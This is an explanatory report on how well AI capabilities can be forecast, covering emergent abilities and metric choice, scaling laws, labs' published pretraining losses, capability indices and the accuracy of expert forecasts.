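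Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each token right half the time should get about one ten-token answer in a thousand completely right. On a test of 100 such questions, it will score zero about nine times in ten, and the researcher may conclude that it lacks the ability.

The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look less strange. If each three-digit sum required getting three independent digits right, whole-answer scores of 8% for the smaller model and 80% for the larger one would correspond to 43% and 93% per digit. That is still a large improvement, but the smaller model was clearly already learning to add.

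Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance seemed to jump with model size when they scored complete answers, but the same outputs improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens had to change to correct each answer. After generating more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance on complete answers.

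"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Signs of emergence appeared under at most five of the collection's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of cases. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point when the model ranks the right option first. The 92% figure is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. In a more direct test, the paper took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice scores had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which uses the probability that the model gave to each option, and the jumps disappeared.

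The researchers also created jumps themselves. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly. They also warned that a wide search will find some jumps by chance, because BIG-Bench's 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give almost 90,000 combinations.

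The 2023 paper concluded that some reported cases of emergence were probably products of the analysis, but it did not rule out emergence altogether. Its evidence is strong for arithmetic in GPT-3, where the researchers could rescore the outputs themselves. It is weaker for Gopher and PaLM, which outsiders could not query at the time.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Switching to a smoother metric solved less than the 2023 paper had suggested. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how closely each score tracked training compute at every step of its calculation, from the raw probabilities to the final mark.

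On a set of school science questions, the probability that a model assigned to the right answer, out of everything it might have written, tracked compute closely, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Comparing the right answer only with the other options on offer reduced that share to about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong reduced it further.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on how a model spreads probability across the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it splits the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model picks the right answer. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it picks that option instead. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, as well as that of the right one.

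The Brier score has the same weakness. Summed over the four options, it is 0.48 in the first case and 0.72 in the second, although the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 in both. In the study, the Brier score tracked compute hardly any better than the share of probability on the right option did.

### Whole tasks still matter

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a 2023 reply to the sceptics, Wei pointed out that people usually want a fully correct answer. An answer of 37 is of little use to someone who asks for 15 + 23, even though it is close to 38. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a similar point with the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Real work, especially reasoning, often requires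 getting many steps right in a row.

Long tasks give this effect its practical importance. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to ask how many steps a model can complete before its chance of a perfect run drops to one half:

number of steps = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, a model with 90% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about seven steps. At 99% accuracy that length is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Going from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score on a benchmark of single steps by less than one percentage point, but it makes that task length ten times longer. This may be part of the reason time horizons have kept doubling while scores on short tests level off.

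Sinha and colleagues also found cases where the formula fails. They gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total, which required no planning. One open model with 32 billion parameters was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of a perfect run fell below half within 15 steps. Its accuracy per step declined over the run, partly because models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Reasoning models largely avoided this problem, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps. Models that notice and correct their errors can do better than the formula predicts.

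For dangerous capabilities, the right metric depends on how someone would use the model. A criminal who needs ten steps to work on the first attempt gets little from a model with 80% accuracy per step, because the chance that all ten succeed is 11%. If the criminal can try ten times without penalty, the chance of at least one complete success is 68%. A skilled criminal who can repair failed steps by hand may benefit from an even less accurate model, so for them the smooth count of correct steps reflects the danger better than the rate of complete successes. An evaluator who reports only complete successes on the first attempt could therefore warn of the danger too late.

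### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found sudden changes that a different metric did not remove. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of text and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on twelve benchmarks, whatever their size. On eight of these, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which included MMLU and the GSM8K word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

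The threshold remained when the team used smoother metrics for MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets on a four-option question by giving every option the same probability. A model can improve that far by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning any right ones. A smooth curve on this metric therefore doesn't by itself show that a skill was already growing.

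The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to that mixture of text and that tokenizer. Even within one set of models, researchers can't locate the threshold until they see a model cross it. A lab that can forecast its loss precisely still can't predict when an ability will appear unless it knows what loss the ability requires.

A flat average may also hide results moving in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty and found that results on hard questions got worse with scale before they got better, while results on easy questions improved, declined, and then improved steadily. The two trends offset each other at first, and the average rose sharply once results on easy questions recovered. Wu and Lo used the separate trends to predict the scale at which the rise would begin.

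More recent work suggests that sudden jumps in ability are partly due to chance. Each training run begins from random numbers, and labs normally train only one model at the largest size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle longer sums than it had seen in training and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Anyone who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump just because the next larger model happened to be in the successful group.

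The team found the same split in a real language model with 500 million parameters. They made 80 copies, scrambled the last layers of each, and retrained them on a mixture of data that included some MMLU questions. With one mixture, some copies scored near zero and others scored 25% or more, and the split remained under a continuous measure of loss. All the copies of a model three times larger scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. But the copies near zero had not learned to answer in multiple-choice form, so this jump is weak evidence about knowledge of the subjects.

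In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause inside the models. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all those with 160 million parameters or more did. The moment of success varied from run to run, but it coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words affect the next one. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the change, that version gained most of the ability. The experiment shows that a sudden change can be real, at least for simple tasks in models that are tiny by current standards. However, these jumps happened during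 training, and larger models tended to learn the task earlier, so someone forecasting the abilities of finished large models might not have been surprised.

These results show that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergent abilities but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reaches the same conclusion, citing sharp changes that researchers have also seen in continuous metrics and inside models. Because training involves randomness, a prediction about one large training run should be stated as a probability.

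### A smooth curve found afterwards is not a forecast

Even where the sceptics were right that improvement was smooth, forecasters still needed a way to predict the next model's scores from it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the abilities were still unpredictable in the sense that the 2023 paper gave no way of knowing in advance which metrics would show abrupt improvement, or when. Wei had made the same objection. His team had found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while the scores stayed flat, but they could not work out from this when the scores would rise. On one task, writing out words from phonetic symbols, the loss itself had a large kink.

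As with baselines, a researcher who chooses a metric after seeing the results can usually find one that makes past progress look orderly. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) sets out a fairer test. Researchers fit a curve to a smooth metric using only the models below the jump, predict the model size at which the ordinary score will rise sharply, and then compare the prediction with the actual result.

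Smooth metrics have worked for some easier predictions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 25 collections of training text. In that experiment, smooth metrics made results on five benchmarks more than 80% predictable from models that used 0.01% of the full compute. This helps a lab choose between training sets for benchmarks it already has, but it helps less with abilities nobody has thought to test or tasks nobody knows how to break into steps.

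### Abilities found after release

Some abilities surprise people because nobody had tried the right prompts. Ganguli and colleagues warned that a model's developers may not know most of what it can do, since users can give it any input. For example, one company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy game, and players soon found they could get it to discuss almost anything.

The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each question. PaLM then set a record on GSM8K without being retrained for the task. It beat a specially trained version of GPT-3 that had a separate checker for its answers. Other researchers then found that models would reason in writing without any examples if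 given the instruction "Let's think step by step," as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts. Wei's 2022 list of emergent abilities reports this effect in a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, from a family that OpenAI had introduced in 2020.

Having models write out their reasoning worked better than having them answer directly only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters, and it made small models perform worse. A lab that tested the technique on a small model first could reasonably have dropped it before learning that it helped larger ones.

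Such discoveries can improve a model as much as a large increase in training compute would. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed prompting methods, tools and other improvements that people can add to a finished model. Most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. On a task where the gain is fivefold, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

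The effect is still large in recent models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger AI systems wrote scaffolding, a program that organises how a model works through a task, for GPT-5.4-mini. The model's average score rose from 0.49 without scaffolding to 0.76, and the best version reached 0.91. All 72 attempts improved the score, though the gains are smaller when the model is already good at the task. A new system from one lab can therefore raise the capabilities of an older model from another, so a safety test that found no dangerous ability may go out of date even though the model has not changed.

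An auditor should treat a late discovery like chain-of-thought prompting mainly as a failure to detect what the model could already do. OpenAI may have accurately predicted GPT-3's loss and its scores with ordinary prompts, and still not known what the model could do with a better prompt. OpenAI could have anticipated the general problem without guessing the technique, for example by adding a margin to its test results to allow for improvements that others might find.

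### What to record before calling something a surprise

The emergence papers contain very few dated expectations. They show that extending a curve would have failed, but not that any particular institution expected a different result. To show that a capability surprised an institution, an auditor needs a record of what the institution expected, on which metric, and when.

The entry for the metric should specify what counts as success, how many questions the test has, how many attempts the model gets, and how its abilities are elicited, including prompts, tools and scaffolding. Where possible, the auditor should also record a smoother measure of the same task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends repeating the analysis with different prompts and with easy and hard questions separated, since a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump still appears.

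The expectation should be a probability or range that the auditor can score, cover a stated period, and include the trend or argument behind it. It has to be dated before anyone at the institution saw results from the new model. If evaluators later change the metric or the elicitation, the auditor should keep the original entry and add a new one.

Suppose a lab tests whether its models can break into a practice computer network in ten steps. Its current model completes 63% of individual steps and 1% of whole attacks. The next model completes 95% of steps and 60% of whole attacks. If the lab had recorded a forecast of about 95% of steps, it could have foreseen the rise from 1% to 60% and should have been ready for it. If it had forecast 80%, which implies about 11% of whole attacks, the model was stronger than expected on both measures. If it had recorded no forecast, an auditor can report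 that the capability rose sharply, but not whether the lab was surprised.

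## Can a lab predict what a model will do before training it?

Before a lab commits a data centre to training one model for weeks or months, it tries to estimate how the model will turn out. Labs can usually forecast a model's pretraining loss quite closely. Forecasting what the finished model will be able to do is harder, because loss is only a rough guide to abilities and the lab keeps changing the model after pretraining.

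### From small runs to a large one

A lab first trains a series of small models, with the same kind of text and the same methods that it plans to use for the large one. It then fits a curve to their losses, usually of the form

L = E + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the lab used, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit E, a and b to the small models' results. They call such a curve a scaling law, although it is only a pattern that has held so far.

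Suppose that training runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute end with losses of 2.500, 2.294 and 2.131. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.206 and the second by 0.163, which is 79% as much. If every further tenfold increase brings 79% of the gain before it, a run with a million units should end at about 1.751. That run would use 10,000 times the compute of the largest observed run, and extrapolating that far magnifies small errors. If the third run had ended at 2.136 instead of 2.131, the same method would have predicted 1.796.

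The lab then has to turn the loss into a score on a task, which takes a second curve. Suppose that models of this kind follow

score = 25% + 75% × σ(20 × (1.8 − L))

on a four-option exam, where σ is the S-shaped function from the Epoch Capabilities Index and 25% is the score from guessing. A loss of 1.751 gives a score of about 80%, and a loss of 1.796 gives 64%. An error of 0.005 in one small run has become an error of 16 points in the forecast.

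All three small models would score about 25% on this exam, so the lab couldn't have found the second curve from them. It would need older, larger models that had already started to improve at the task. A lab can therefore forecast the growth of an ability its models already partly have much better than it can forecast the first signs of a new one. The loss thresholds that Du, Zeng and colleagues found are an extreme case, because nobody could locate them until a model had crossed them.

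### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test of predicting a large model's loss from smaller models. The company fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results from the run, and the final loss was close to the prediction.

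OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short programs, as measured by HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. It based its predictions on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded them before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. GPT-4 came close to the prediction in the one group OpenAI reported in detail. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

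The metric was the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly than the share of problems solved but is harder to interpret. For example, a model that solves each of two problems on a quarter of its attempts gets the same score on this metric as a model that always solves the first and solves the second on one attempt in 16. Their average pass rates, however, are 25% and 53%.

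One task, "hindsight neglect", broke the pattern. In it, a model reads about someone who took a bet and has to judge whether taking it was wise. Accepting a 90% chance of losing $900 for a 10% chance of winning $5 is a bad bet, even if the person happens to win. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged bets by their results. Anyone who extended that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got nearly all the questions right.

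OpenAI's predictions are better evidence of foresight than most of the research on emergence, because the company wrote them down in advance. But OpenAI chose which predictions to publish, and it published none for the professional exams, such as the American bar exam, where GPT-4's scores drew the most attention.

### How often task scores can be extrapolated

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) later repeated the exercise with models they could train and inspect themselves. They predicted the scores of two models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using small models that took only 1% of the larger models' compute. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, they predicted both models' scores to within two percentage points. Their errors were larger on tasks where the score fluctuated between saved versions of the same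 model.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data to see how typical such successes are. Scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could also alter the pattern completely.

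The two findings are compatible because researchers demonstrating a method can focus on tasks that suit it, while a lab worried about a dangerous ability has to forecast that ability even if it improves irregularly. The 39% figure is probably closer to the lab's situation, although it comes from small models and ordinary benchmarks.

Outsiders who can't train a series of small models can extrapolate from published results instead. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark scores. The researchers made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. With strong elicitation, they expected the best systems to solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software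 faults, by the start of 2026. By then, Anthropic had reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model on the test. An error of about six points is respectable for a forecast made a year ahead. But the method works only for benchmarks that already have a series of model scores, and it uses the release date as a proxy for everything labs do to improve their models.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

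Labs rarely disclosed their losses until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released a series of log-perplexities going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). It is the logarithmic score for forecasts, applied to text.

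A log-perplexity is easier to picture as a typical probability. For a model with a log-perplexity of 0.91, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct next token is e^(−0.91), or about 40%. The table combines figures from two news summaries, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's Chinese-language *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

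| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also associated a log-perplexity loss of about 0.76 with the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics, and forecast further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, without specifying which ones. A model in that range would typically give the correct token a probability of about one half.

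*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses OpenAI's measurements of 13 models' losses on a fixed set of its own code that it had held out of training. The paper fits two straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The second line covers only nine months of releases, so its slope is uncertain. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as about four to ten times.

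The difference matters for Pachocki's forecast. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026 with a log-perplexity of 0.761. At the new pace, a released model would reach 0.70 in about five months, around April 2027, compared with nearly three years at the old pace.

### Could the acceleration be an artefact?

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

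A more specific version of the worry is that newer models may have improved faster at predicting code than at predicting other text, because labs have put more emphasis on code in recent training. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models that anyone can download. He measured their losses on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all published after the models' training data ended. The three measurements correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed when he swapped one for another. This makes the objection less likely to be right, but Ivanov could not run the test on OpenAI's models or its private code.

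Another possible problem is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it changes if the same text is divided into fewer tokens. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with an old tokenizer and 900 with a new one. If two models predict the whole file equally well, each with a total of 910, the one using the old tokenizer averages 0.91 per token and the one using the new tokenizer averages 1.01, so the second looks worse. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, they may hide some real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would make the later acceleration look greater. The tokenizer change would not explain the steep fall in 2026.

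OpenAI could answer much of this by publishing losses for the same 13 models on several kinds of text, measured per character instead of per token.

### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 by publishing its own losses. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, agreed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection was that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning.

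机器之心 reports the figures Kaplan used to make the point. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Loss is on a different scale for each company, so it can only be used to compare models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
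| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have expected GPT-4.5 to be the strongest of these four OpenAI models, but it came third.

These examples come from the period when labs were introducing reasoning models, so they show loss at its weakest as a predictor. By contrast, Kaplan's data on three unreleased Anthropic models show loss falling from 0.238 to 0.231 and then 0.225 between August and November 2026, while index scores rose from 175.8 to 181.8 and then 186.3. The total gain of 10.5 points equals the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came with no fall in loss. Anthropic may have improved its reinforcement learning between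 August and November, so pretraining may not account for all of the unreleased models' gain.

Ivanov estimated how much of models' progress is not explained by lower loss. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress came from something other than lower loss, mainly better training after pretraining. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, but that figure comes from the same models he used to fit it. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applied to the leading closed labs.

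Even the half that comes with lower loss is hard to forecast, because the capability gained from a given fall in loss changes. According to 机器之心, METR found that in 2026 the rise in Epoch index scores sped up much less than the fall in OpenAI's loss. A forecast based on how many index points earlier models gained for a given fall in loss would have been too high.

Training compute, the input to the first of the lab's two curves, has become an even weaker guide to capabilities. Kaplan said that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, which is a problem for laws that use compute to identify powerful models. A scaling law describes one method of training. When researchers find a better method,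 the lab gets a lower loss from the same compute and has to fit the curve again. The old curve doesn't show when the next such discovery will happen.

Loss still has one advantage over a capability index, which a lab can compute only after the model has acquired its abilities. The lab can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so an unexpectedly low loss gives staff some warning while there is time to plan more tests.

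### Scoring a forecast that names a loss

Nobody could ever prove Pachocki's forecast wrong as stated, because "transformative" has no agreed test and some striking new capability appears every few months whatever happens to the loss. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also suggested that a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That suggestion can't be proved wrong either, because it sets no date by which the advances must come.

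An auditor could make the forecast gradable by splitting it into two parts, one about timing and one about capabilities. For timing, forecasters could spread probability over the dates when OpenAI might finish pretraining a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 or less, measured on the same code and with the same tokenizer as in November 2026. The auditor could score these forecasts with the CRPS. For capabilities, OpenAI could list 20 tasks that its model at 0.732 fails, and state for each the probability that a model at 0.70 will succeed within six months of finishing pretraining. If OpenAI never trained such a model, the auditor would cancel the capability forecasts instead of counting them as misses.

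The baseline should be a forecast for the same 20 tasks by someone who knows only the date. At the recent pace, log-perplexity falls from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, and the lab's reinforcement learning and tools improve over the same period. If the date-only forecast is as accurate as the one based on loss, knowing the loss has added nothing. A lab could test this more directly by giving identical reinforcement learning to an older and a newer base model (one fresh from pretraining) and comparing the results. Outsiders can't run that experiment on closed models.

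The link between 0.76 and mathematics isn't yet evidence for the measure, because Pachocki drew it after the results were in. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged related problems, including that loss is detached from the tests people would act on and that nobody knows how low it can go.

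The unknown floor also affects the timing forecast, because progress in the scaling-law formula slows as the loss L approaches the floor E. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.40, a model at 0.732 has covered less than half the distance from GPT-3.5's 0.99. If the floor is 0.68, the model has covered more than four fifths, and the rest could take much longer than a straight line implies.

Loss would also become less useful for forecasting if the industry adopted limits based on it, because labs would then have a reason to make their losses look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite log-perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but might find it harder to judge a lab that changed its tokenizer or trained its models to predict several tokens at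 once. Kaplan pointed out, in 机器之心's account, that such changes do a lab almost no commercial harm, since no customer pays for a low pretraining loss. By contrast, making a model score worse on a capability index usually means making a worse product.

### How far ahead of trend was Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI considered a major advance in writing software exploits. The jump in its general capabilities is a good test case for ways to measure surprise, because people described it as anything from ordinary progress to eight months of progress in two.

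Anthropic introduced its own capability index in the system card for this model, the document that describes its tests. The company adapted Epoch AI's method, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It published the size of the jump in months only indirectly. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, gives the two numbers an auditor needs. A line through eight earlier Anthropic models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, rises by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview lies about 5.8 points above it. So the model was

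5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years

ahead of trend, or about five months.

The figure of eight months comes from a different calculation. For the first system card, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which model it chose as the breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4. Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6, and two months at 4.3 times the old rate equal about 8.6 months of progress at the old rate.

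That total includes the two months of progress expected on the old trend, so by this method Mythos Preview was about 6.6 months ahead of trend. The lower ratio comes from putting the break at Claude Opus 4.5, about four and a half months before Mythos Preview. At 1.86 times the old speed, that period produces just over eight months of progress, which puts Mythos Preview about four months ahead. These two leads are closer together than the ratios behind them, 4.3 and 1.86, and the simpler method's estimate of five months falls between them.

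| Method | Time since the starting point | Ordinary progress in that time | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the line through Opus 4.6 | 2 months | about 7 months | about 5 |
| Two lines, breaking at Opus 4.6 | 2 months | about 8.6 months | about 6.6 |
| Two lines, breaking at Opus 4.5 | 4.5 months | about 8.4 months | about 4 |

The first method is the best of the three for an audit, because the other two estimate a new slope from only two or three models. Anthropic warned that the error bars were large because few of its benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview. For Claude Mythos 5, a later model of similar strength, it gave a 95% interval of about four points either way. If the same margin applied to Mythos Preview, that model would have been between two and nine months ahead.

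The choice of index matters even more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that outside estimates using Epoch AI's public version put Mythos Preview on the existing trend, but reads Anthropic's version as showing about six months of progress in two months. Anthropic's index may measure strong models better because it includes more benchmarks, or it may overstate Claude's capabilities because the company develops its models with those benchmarks in mind.

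Anthropic also recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and tests, which can change earlier models' scores. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a score of 161.3 and described such shifts as well within its error bars. In Kaplan's December figures, Claude Fable 5, which had shared a system card with Mythos 5, scored 169.9. The two models may differ somewhat, but the 8.6-point gap is larger than Mythos Preview's distance from trend. An auditor who mixed scores from old and new documents could therefore misjudge whether a model broke from trend. Anthropic guarded against a similar mistake by recalculating the index for each past release date with only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break from trend when it first appeared.

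None of this shows that the jump surprised Anthropic. The company did not publish a forecast for Mythos Preview, and its staff had information that a trend line leaves out. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but kept the details secret. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes the model's lead to its greater size. A lab chooses a model's size before training and can include it in a forecast, while an outsider who extends a line through release dates can't. So some of the five months may have surprised only people outside the company.

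Later models give a rough test of whether the jump was the start of a faster trend. Opus 4.7 was one point above the old trend line, and Opus 4.8 was also on trend. Opus 5 was above the line, at about the level of Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not interpret this as a further acceleration. 机器之心 reports that on the December version of the index, Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 169.9 and Opus 5.5, from September, scored 177.4. The gain was 7.5 points in about three months, or 30 points a year. Extending the old line of 13.6 points a year would have given a forecast of three to four points for that period, and extending the steepest slope in the Mythos Preview analysis would have given about 17.

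## How well did experts and forecasters foresee recent AI progress?

To judge whether a new capability should have surprised a lab or a regulator, an auditor needs to know what informed outsiders expected at the time. An institution has little excuse for missing a capability that most outsiders expected, and a better one if nearly all of them missed it too, though a lab also has private results that should have helped. Researchers and forecasters have recorded dated predictions about AI since 2016, and many are now old enough to score.

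### Forecasts made several years ahead

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants thought an Olympiad gold medal so unlikely, ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were a mixture of domain experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. They forecast long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as nearer events that would show who was accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

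| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A calibrated forecaster should not be surprised in the same direction every time. If each figure is the chance the group gave to a result at least that good, a calibrated group's average should be near 50%. On four unrelated questions, such a group would average 9.7% or less about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less about one time in 25. The true odds are less extreme because the questions were related: better language models contributed to all four results. Still, both groups clearly expected slower progress than occurred,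 and the superforecasters were further off.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the experts' lead on AI is no reason to prefer experts in general.

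Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues", partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median did slightly better than "no change", though the evidence for this is weak, and it did not beat the trend. An auditor should therefore compare an institution's forecasts with a panel's median and with the trend line, which are both harder to beat than a typical expert.

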